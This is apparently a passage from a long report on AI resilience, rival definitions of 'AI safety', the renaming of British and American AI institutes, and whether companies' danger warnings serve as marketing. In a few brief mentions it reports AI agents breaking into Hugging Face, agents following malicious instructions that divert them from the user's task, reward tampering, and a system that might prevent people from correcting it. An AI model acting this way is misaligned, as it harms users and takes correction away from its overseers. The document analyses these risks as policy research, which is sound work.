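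Resilience may not stay neglected for long. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", though that money still has to be turned into working defences.

The main objection is that resilience may come too late. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's reply to the 2025 essay, stresses that the world urgently needs better governance and progress on alignment. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) were not replying to Kapoor and colleagues, but *Load-Bearing* gives the objection some support by warning that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

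The argument about slow organisations can also count against relying on resilience. If hospitals and power companies take years to adopt AI, they may also take years to protect themselves from it. A criminal gang has no procurement committee or safety regulator, so it can start using a new model the day it comes out. And if Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years, we have little time to reform institutions first.

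How much this objection matters depends on whether people can recover from a failure and learn from it. Courts can learn from invented citations, and companies from ordinary cyberattacks, because these failures are frequent and survivable. Resilience would help less against an engineered pandemic, and hardly at all against a system that could prevent people from correcting it. Kapoor and colleagues include alignment among their defences, so their disagreement with people who fear those outcomes is partly about priorities.

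Limits on access can also give people time to become more resilient. The secrecy about the newly found encryption weaknesses does this, but it will protect only those who replace the affected methods before someone else discovers the same weaknesses.

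## How scholars, laws and government institutes define AI safety

A faulty hospital alarm and an AI agent that breaks into strangers' computers need different remedies, so it matters which problem people mean when they put "AI safety" in a law or an institute's name. Scholars disagree about what the field should include, and the answer affects which research gets funded and whom governments consult.

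### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it applies that discipline's methods to AI. Those methods include finding hazards, estimating their likelihood, and reducing the total risk.

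Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first conception, broad as it may sound, excludes plenty of work on the ethics of AI because that work has a purpose other than preventing harm. For example, a philosopher may ask whether a government has the right to let software decide who gets benefits, even if the software makes no mistakes. Research on using AI to give citizens more say in politics is also excluded, because it aims to do good.

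Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often speak and act as though it were false. As evidence, they quote descriptions of the field by people who work in it. The AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers publish, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, introduced the subject with the fear that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, explicitly rejects the broad conception, denying that the goal is to "prevent all harms from AI".

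The Engineering Conception has supporters too. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed using system safety, a branch of safety engineering, to bring together research on ethics and research on extreme risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering definition would leave out both Bostrom's arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license very large training runs.

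These quotations show that prominent people use the term narrowly, but they don't show how common this use is. Two other teams tried to measure what researchers work on and who they work with.

### What researchers publish, and with whom

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", then added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards, and contained the papers on human extinction.

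Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, but their search favoured that result. Searching for "robust" finds many papers on robustness, and some of their authors may never have called their work AI safety. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where many people who worry about advanced AI publish. It shows that a lot of ordinary technical work on safe AI exists, but it doesn't show what most self-described AI safety researchers do.

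Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors, from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keyword. About 45% matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% matched both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

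The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people's labels more alike. Also, 51% of these authors had papers that matched terms from both fields. The percentages Roytburg and Miller give for each field and for the whole network are consistent only if they assigned each of those authors to one side. The figure therefore can't describe people who work only on safety or only on ethics, though Roytburg and Miller interpret it that way.

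Roytburg and Miller also argue that a handful of people hold the safety and ethics communities together. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to which field the authors work in. Another of their measures points to a smaller divide. A chain of five co-authorships or fewer connects 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The communities are somewhat separate, but about half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both.

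### Two tests for a good definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and don't think current usage should settle that. They propose judging a concept by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether using it would help reduce harm from AI.

They argue that the Catastrophic Conception fails the first test because much technical work applies to small and large harms alike. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained them. Most experiments use existing models, so the Catastrophic Conception would exclude them unless the researchers also argued that the results will apply to future systems. The Engineering Conception fails this test too, because it leaves out theoretical work.

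For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second gives priority to future catastrophes and the third to engineering methods, so both automatically pass over some useful projects and experts. If preventing catastrophes is the best use of money, the first community will still give it priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it isn't the best use. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places.

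The first argument is persuasive, at least for technical research. The second is weaker, because the broad community does well only if it ranks projects on merit, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate. A real one would also be swayed by fashion and donors' interests. A narrow field also doesn't have to leave other harms unattended. Cancer patients still get treatment even though cardiologists don't study cancer. Completing the argument would require evidence that the narrow use of the term takes money or attention away from other work on harm.

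A broad definition can also be easy to exploit. If any work meant to reduce harm counts as safety research, a company can use that label for an ordinary improvement in accuracy.

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* answers a different objection to the broad view, which is that fixes for today's systems won't work on superintelligence. It points out that aviation safety grew from early inspections into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Like resilience, this approach works best for failures that people can survive.

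### Whether the meaning of "safety" has crept

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines how the word "safety" came to cover so much, but doesn't defend a definition. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the idea of concept creep in 2016, arguing that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts.

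Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, where a safe system is usually one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for cars and industrial electronics use this definition. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI safety has broadened to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy, and human extinction. It has also expanded from injury and severe trauma to milder harms, such as anxiety, loneliness and compulsive use of chatbots. They think the technology is one cause of this broadening, because older machines could not converse with lonely people.

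They see both benefits and costs in a broad meaning. It encourages developers to look for harms they would once have ignored, and to say clearly which ones they have dealt with. But it also causes disputes within the field and may leave the word "safety" covering too much. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

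The history supports only part of this account. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed their new field in 2012 because they feared superhuman machines, so extinction was part of AI safety from the start. It looks like a later addition only if one starts from the safety of cars and power stations. Extinction is also not an entirely new kind of harm, since it would be the worst possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk includes humanity losing the ability to shape its own future, which traditional safety assessments do not cover. Injustice is a clearer example of the term widening to cover new harms.

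Some of Fearnley and Habli's evidence for downward creep is shaky. They cite a study in which the mental state of more than 34.4% of "participants" got worse after talking to chatbots, but those participants were simulated users. They also quote the European Union's AI Act as banning manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 draft. The final Act requires "significant harm", which can still be psychological. They illustrate the change with examples and don't count how usage has shifted over time.

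Even so, they are right that people now use the word in very different senses, and this affects who counts as an expert. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions of AI safety to include people who study social harms as well as people who study catastrophes. But if the term covers every harm from AI, nobody is an expert on all of it. A researcher who studies deceptive models may not know why nurses ignore alarms or how viruses are made. A parliamentary committee that asks for "an AI safety expert" will probably get whichever kind is most famous. It would do better to name the harm and then look for someone who understands it.

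### The safety engineers' complaint

Some safety engineers complain that the AI field adopted their vocabulary but not their methods. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

Chauncey Starr was an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which gave engineers a figure to design for. This was roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

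Industrial standards contain similar figures. Safety integrity levels limit how often a protective device may fail when somebody needs it. At level 1, the lowest, an emergency shutdown system may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. At level 4, the limit is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in AI companies' safety frameworks. Some companies promise evidence that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or what probability would be acceptable. Khlaaf and West also accuse the companies of changing the meaning of technical terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers set the target first and use the safety case to show that the system meets it, but Google DeepMind uses a safety case in its framework to help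 set the target. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it often means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A military official who sees these familiar terms may wrongly assume that the model has met the standards they usually imply.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, Dobbe adds that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. The argument draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which Dobbe had already applied to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One of Leveson's lessons is that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. A face-recognition program that never makes a mistake could help a government persecute a minority. A system can also be safe without perfectly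 reliable parts. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews get new measurements on the way and are trained to respond to sudden changes.

On this view, calling a model safe in isolation makes no sense. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, and that simpler software may be better where lives are at stake.

Dobbe's distinction improves the unreliability view by emphasizing whether anyone can catch an error, which the appeals staff in Idaho could not do.

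The complaint about missing figures is hard to answer, but the engineers' remedy doesn't cover every danger. Hazard analysis begins with a particular use in a particular place, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses. That is a good reason to keep the model out of a power station's control room, but keeping it out won't stop a criminal from using it elsewhere. Khlaaf and West also dismiss many fears about capability as speculative. They wrote in April 2025, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before anyone announced that models had found weaknesses in encryption.

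They also reject human performance as a standard for AI in defence, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a reasonable warning about weapons, but applying the same rule to robotaxis would mean ignoring the best evidence that they prevent injuries.

### The case for a narrow term

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, argues on practical grounds for using the term narrowly. Albergotti compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. If the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions, it would have more to do than any single organisation could do well. Albergotti also warns that putting biological weapons and the diversity of AI-generated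 pictures under the same heading exposes both to "toxic political discourse".

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending software fair are different projects and need different names. He also guessed that bias researchers were broadening the term "AI safety" to undermine work on preventing extinction. He gave no evidence that this was their motive.

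Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its AI Bill of Rights blueprint, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said that academics and the "trust and safety" teams at technology companies did the early work on safe algorithms and always defined safety broadly. She said the British government tried to narrow the term in 2023 by concentrating on technical problems with future systems.

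Nelson is right that people worked on a broad range of harms early on, but they didn't usually call it "AI safety". *Alignment and safety, part one* quotes its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which says "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk. Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for accidents of every size, but even they treated fairness and privacy as separate subjects.

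Neither history determines how governments should use the term now. Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety is more useful, because a public agency needs a job it can realistically do. But that is mainly a reason to assign different harms to different teams, which a government can do whatever it calls them.

### One model under two American definitions

Wang shows how much the definition matters by comparing two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" concerns harm from the ordinary use of a product, and calls for testing, independent checks and careful use of data. The blueprint also covers discrimination, privacy and the right to deal with a human being instead of an automated system.

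California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

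Wang points out that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. A hospital, for example, might use an assistant built on a frontier model to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

| What the developer and hospital did | Blueprint | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the model thoroughly for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and can shut it down. Never checked it on the hospital's patients, and it misses serious illness more often in Black patients. | Fails | Passes |
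| Tested it on the hospital's patients, found it equally accurate for every group, and let patients ask for a nurse instead. Never checked whether it could help make a weapon, and cannot shut it down. | Passes | Fails |

The blueprint uses Epic's widely installed sepsis alarm as an example of an unsafe or ineffective system. SB 1047 would not have applied to it, because training a sepsis alarm costs far less than the bill's $100 million threshold.

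Neither document had legal force. The blueprint was only guidance, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after a fight that divided AI companies. In his veto message he objected, as Dobbe might have, that the bill applied to models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

A year later Newsom signed into law SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human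 oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover the deaths of 1,000 patients if a medical model killed them one at a time through ordinary mistakes.

### Two tracks in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices. It addresses most other serious risks through two sets of rules, one for risky uses and one for powerful models.

| | Risky uses | Powerful models |
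|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | Its job, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits, or acting as a safety component in certain medical devices | High-impact general capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Main duties | Risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, protecting the model from theft |
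| Typical harm | A missed diagnosis or an unfair refusal | A biological attack or loss of control |

The imaginary hospital assistant could fall under both tracks. The company that sold it to the hospital would have to comply with the first and the developer of the underlying model with the second, so passing one set of tests would not excuse failing the other. This arrangement is better than choosing between the two American definitions.

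The second track is narrower in practice than the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The 2025 code of practice, which helps developers comply, names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Dobbe doubts that the first track will be enough, because product standards focus on technical measures while many accidents depend on how people use the product. Dobbe also cites a campaign group's research showing that people from the technology industry dominate the European committees that write the standards.

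### The categories in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has no legal force, but it is the closest thing governments have to a shared list of risks. The 2026 edition groups them by how the harm arises. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

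Dobbe recounts that the first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. None of these has its own heading in the 2026 edition.

Dobbe objects to the 2025 edition's description of malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm". A patient or nurse may not foresee that a product will fail, but a developer who knows about the fault can. Calling the harm unintended may shift the blame from the company that could have prevented it to the person using the product.

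### How the institutes dropped "safety"

Wang describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups that disagree about its meaning to work together under it. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term this way, covering civil rights, lost jobs and biological security in one document. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

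The British institute originally planned to test for a wide range of harms, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy, according to early plans quoted by Fearnley and Habli. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, particularly those involving national security and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

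Much of the technical work continued. The institute's 2025 research agenda covers chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, crime, AI systems that act autonomously, and AI's influence on people. The institute also tests developers' safeguards and funds alignment research.

The new name fits only part of that work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for protecting an AI system against deliberate attack. Habli also distinguishes the two by intention, and treats malicious harm as a security matter. By Habli's rule, testing whether a terrorist could use a model is security work, but loss of control would still be a safety problem because it is unintended. Lin and colleagues define security more narrowly than the British government does, since their definition doesn't cover a model that readily helps a terrorist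 without being attacked.

The American change had more to do with regulation. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that building things such as reliable power plants would win the AI future, and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Khlaaf and West reply that engineers make power plants reliable with the safety methods his remark belittled. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

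The American centre still tests for danger. Its 2025 instructions were to make voluntary agreements with companies, evaluate models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden access and foreign influence in rival countries' models. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The centre also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's misleading claims, a measure that has little to do with any of the three conceptions of AI safety.

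Albergotti had warned in March 2024 that linking safety with bias would draw safety into political fights. The British promise not to focus on bias and Lutnick's complaint about censorship both fit that warning, though they don't prove that the broad definition caused the changes. Both countries still test models for risks from weapons and cyberattacks. Neither institute checks hospital alarms or benefit formulas, but they did little of that under their old names either, because both focused on advanced models from the start.

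## Whether warnings of danger sell AI

Governments test frontier models mostly for dangers that the models' own developers have described, often in alarming terms. Many critics regard those descriptions as advertising. They argue that when a company announces that its model could cause a catastrophe and journalists repeat the announcement, customers and investors conclude that a model so dangerous must be very powerful, and pay more for the product or the company's shares.

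The third step works better for some dangers than for others. When a company warns that criminals could use its model to break into computers, it also tells customers that the model is good with software and does what its user asks. A warning about loss of control is a much stranger advertisement, because the company is telling customers that the product may stop obeying them.

### From "criti-hype" to a sales pitch

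Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) gives his definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was faulting critics of technology who accept a company's boasts and add only that the results will be terrible. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European AI Act focused on the fear that such software would manipulate emotions on a mass scale, a fear that assumes the software works. Campaigners had to redirect attention to the harm it was already doing.

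Criti-hype now has a second meaning, which Jones (2026) defines in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". In Vinsel's sense, a critic can be guilty of criti-hype by mistake and gain nothing from it. Jones is describing a sales technique. Accusing companies of using it is more serious and needs evidence about what they gain or intend. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the supposed gains as publicity, influence over regulation, and investment.

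In *"AI safety" is AI hype*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) extended the charge to the whole field. In March 2024 the investment firm SV Angel published an optimistic open letter about AI, with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the first signatories. Bender called it the work of the "AI Safety" crowd, and people in that crowd protested that they had nothing in common with the letter. She replied that the optimists and the doomsayers sound almost the same, and that some people had signed both this letter and the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

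Her main example was a *TIME* article about a US government-commissioned report that warned of an "extinction-level threat". She complained that the article relied on AI companies' forecasts, and that the fear of AI-designed weapons assumed chatbots were far more useful than a web search or a library. Her doubt about chatbots' usefulness looks much weaker now for hacking, but in biology it still has some support from the 2025 laboratory trial, where AI gave novices no clear advantage.

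Bender shows that optimists and doomsayers both assume AI is or soon will be extremely powerful, but not that this assumption led anyone to buy anything. The report she attacked also recommended that Congress outlaw training above a certain amount of computing power, which an industry would be unlikely to propose in its advertising.

The versions from autumn 2026 are more careful about motive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He jokes that a technology that could end civilisation can surely manage your work emails. Richard Seymour, in the Jacobin essay, accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them. He objects that they start by describing a model's behaviour as if it had goals, then treat those goals as real causes inside the machine. That may be a fair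 complaint about the language, but an agent could break into someone's computers without having an inner life.

### GPT-2 and the charge of a false alarm

Critics often begin with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and published a much smaller version instead. TechCentral.ie reported that the feared uses included writing misleading news articles and impersonating people online.

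In May OpenAI switched to a staged release. The version it had published in February was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review, and the next was about a quarter. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the full model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported later that year that it had found no malicious uses of the released versions. It also reported that its partners had found the model's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very difficult to detect, and that five other groups had already built their own copies of the complete model. OpenAI released the full version in November.

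People call this a false alarm because no flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed, and because companies have since given the public far stronger models. That seems right for GPT-2. OpenAI's finding covers only the smaller versions, so it doesn't prove that releasing everything in February would have been harmless, but the five copies suggest that holding the model back could have gained only a few months. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* had defended the decision on the more general principle that developers must consider misuse before they publish.

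OpenAI's warning may have been sincere even though it was a false alarm. The company had no commercial product in February 2019, and it would otherwise have given away the model it was withholding. But it set up a profit-making arm the following month and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. That timing is consistent with the critics' charge, though a model that wrote better than any before it would have impressed Microsoft even without a warning.

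### Mythos Preview and the bomb shelter

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test, because by then the company had a lot to sell. Most of its customers could not use the model. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the organisations that received it to repair software flaws, according to Coinlive.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared the company to someone who announces that a bomb is about to fall on your head and offers you a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people use safety as an excuse to keep AI in a few hands. Altman was talking about a competitor, and his own company had withheld GPT-2 for similar reasons. He conceded that some of the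 security concerns were real.

He alleges both exaggeration and exploitation, and the exaggeration is easier to check because the people who maintain a program can try to reproduce a reported flaw. In April, though, outsiders had to take Anthropic's total of "thousands" largely on trust, since publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), published in On my Om, calls the model's name apt because a *mythos* is a story that people accept without verifying it.

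Software repairs had surged by November, which made the story look more credible. Tools other than Mythos Preview could have found the flaws, so the repairs are stronger evidence of the general danger than of Anthropic's figure.

It is harder to establish that companies exploit warnings of danger to sell AI. A company that restricts a release gives up sales for a time, though scarcity can also make a product more desirable. In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch calls Anthropic's branding "wildly successful" and says it consists mainly of dire warnings from Dario Amodei. But Katch also credits the company's growth to users who like Claude, and there is no obvious way to tell how much the warnings and the product each contributed.

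The clearest use of danger in marketing was a television commercial that Anthropic ran in July during a World Cup quarterfinal. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it opens with a burning house, then shows software scanning the faces in a crowd. A voice asks who will "hit the brakes" if necessary, and the picture changes to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions". Altman wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire.

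This advertisement, however, asks viewers to trust Anthropic because Anthropic worries. It doesn't follow the four steps, and nothing in it suggests that Claude must be brilliant because it could kill you. A company could ask for trust in the same way when selling a fairly ordinary product, as carmakers do when they advertise crash tests. Anthropic may well profit more from looking responsible than from looking dangerous.

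Warnings of danger also seem to be unusual in paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If frightening people reliably sold AI, more companies would probably pay for ads that do it.

### Jacob Coxon and the calls to slow down

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a public post. He said the leading companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and kept his job there, backed him up and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

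In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) says such warnings then dominated the news for a week, although more famous people had given similar ones before. Kahn attributes the attention to the Hugging Face break-in, people's own experience with agents, and the timing, since Anthropic was about to go public and OpenAI was moving towards that.

The heads of both companies soon responded. Altman said OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown, coordinated with its rivals. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading developers in democratic countries. He said companies might need an exemption from competition law to arrange one. He also promised to let independent evaluators work permanently in Anthropic's offices.

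Three months earlier the two companies had made similar appeals. In a single fortnight in June, they called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for share listings, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Much of the press reported that Anthropic wanted a pause, but Bode shows in *Selling You The End Of The World* that Anthropic had written that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. Bode considers the coverage free marketing. The coverage is good evidence for the second step of the claim, since journalists made the warning stronger when they repeated it.

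Coxon wanted development to stop, but his warning could also serve the company he was leaving. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

### Whether investors pay for danger

If warnings of danger sell AI, sales or valuations should rise more after a warning than they would have without it. The best support for this claim comes from interviews with analysts. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence says the supposed danger helps AI companies because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also says a company promoting its shares wants this sort of attention.

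Others in the same article disagreed. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings with investors. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers feared the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company.

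Anthropic's share sale seems at first to test whether warnings of danger sell AI. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reports that a draft of its prospectus gave about 80 pages to risks. The shares began trading on 19 November. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that the price ended the day at $97.17, up 17%.

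A warning of extinction didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares, but we can't tell whether it made them buy, because nobody offered the same shares without it. Investors also knew how fast Anthropic was growing. A first-day rise of 17% is common in American listings, and anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 13% by the evening.

Serazio makes a similar argument about the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development, pointing to the hundreds of billions of dollars of investment that followed. But better models also came out after the letter, and they could explain the investment.

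Share prices react quickly to claims about what AI can do. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reports that IBM's shares fell 13% in February after Anthropic announced that its AI could work on old computer code. A "doomsday memo" about AI also circulated that week, and several companies named in it, including Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more. Anthropic's announcement moved IBM's share price without any talk of catastrophe. The memo did predict trouble, but it hurt companies that AI seemed to threaten, which doesn't show that it helped companies that sell AI.

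The most systematic study, Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), is only indirectly relevant. It covers American shares in general, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered, then tested whether shares that tend to move with each kind of news earn different returns. News about malicious use had no reliable effect, and there was too little distinct coverage of AI system failures to test that category. Only the misinformation category showed an effect, and Shen thinks it mostly picked up news about regulation.

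Nvidia is also a large counterexample. Its chips train most frontier models, and it is one of the world's most valuable companies, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls talk of extinction "complete nonsense", according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026). A company can evidently make a lot of money from AI without warning of its dangers, although Nvidia might benefit from other people's warnings.

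### Warnings that cost something

If companies warn of danger in order to sell AI, we would expect them to stop when warning hurts their business. But Anthropic kept warning after the US government forced it to withdraw two models in June, and after Donald Trump dismissed the talk of danger as a "HOAX" that helped China. OpenAI also made sacrifices. It paused training of its most advanced models, and Altman ruled out a share listing in 2026, partly because of concerns about safety. However, he also hinted that the business wasn't ready, so the delay may be a smaller sacrifice than it seems.

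The calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence of sacrifice. A company that offers to slow down if all its rivals do the same gets credit for the offer but gives up nothing until they agree.

Altman's record doesn't clearly support either side. In April he accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), he complained that talk of extinction and lost jobs had made AI look terrifying. In September he joined the calls to slow down. If he thought fear was good for sales, he probably wouldn't have tried to reduce it in August. He might have changed his mind by September because of the summer's incidents, or because the public had become frightened and wanted to hear that somebody was in charge.

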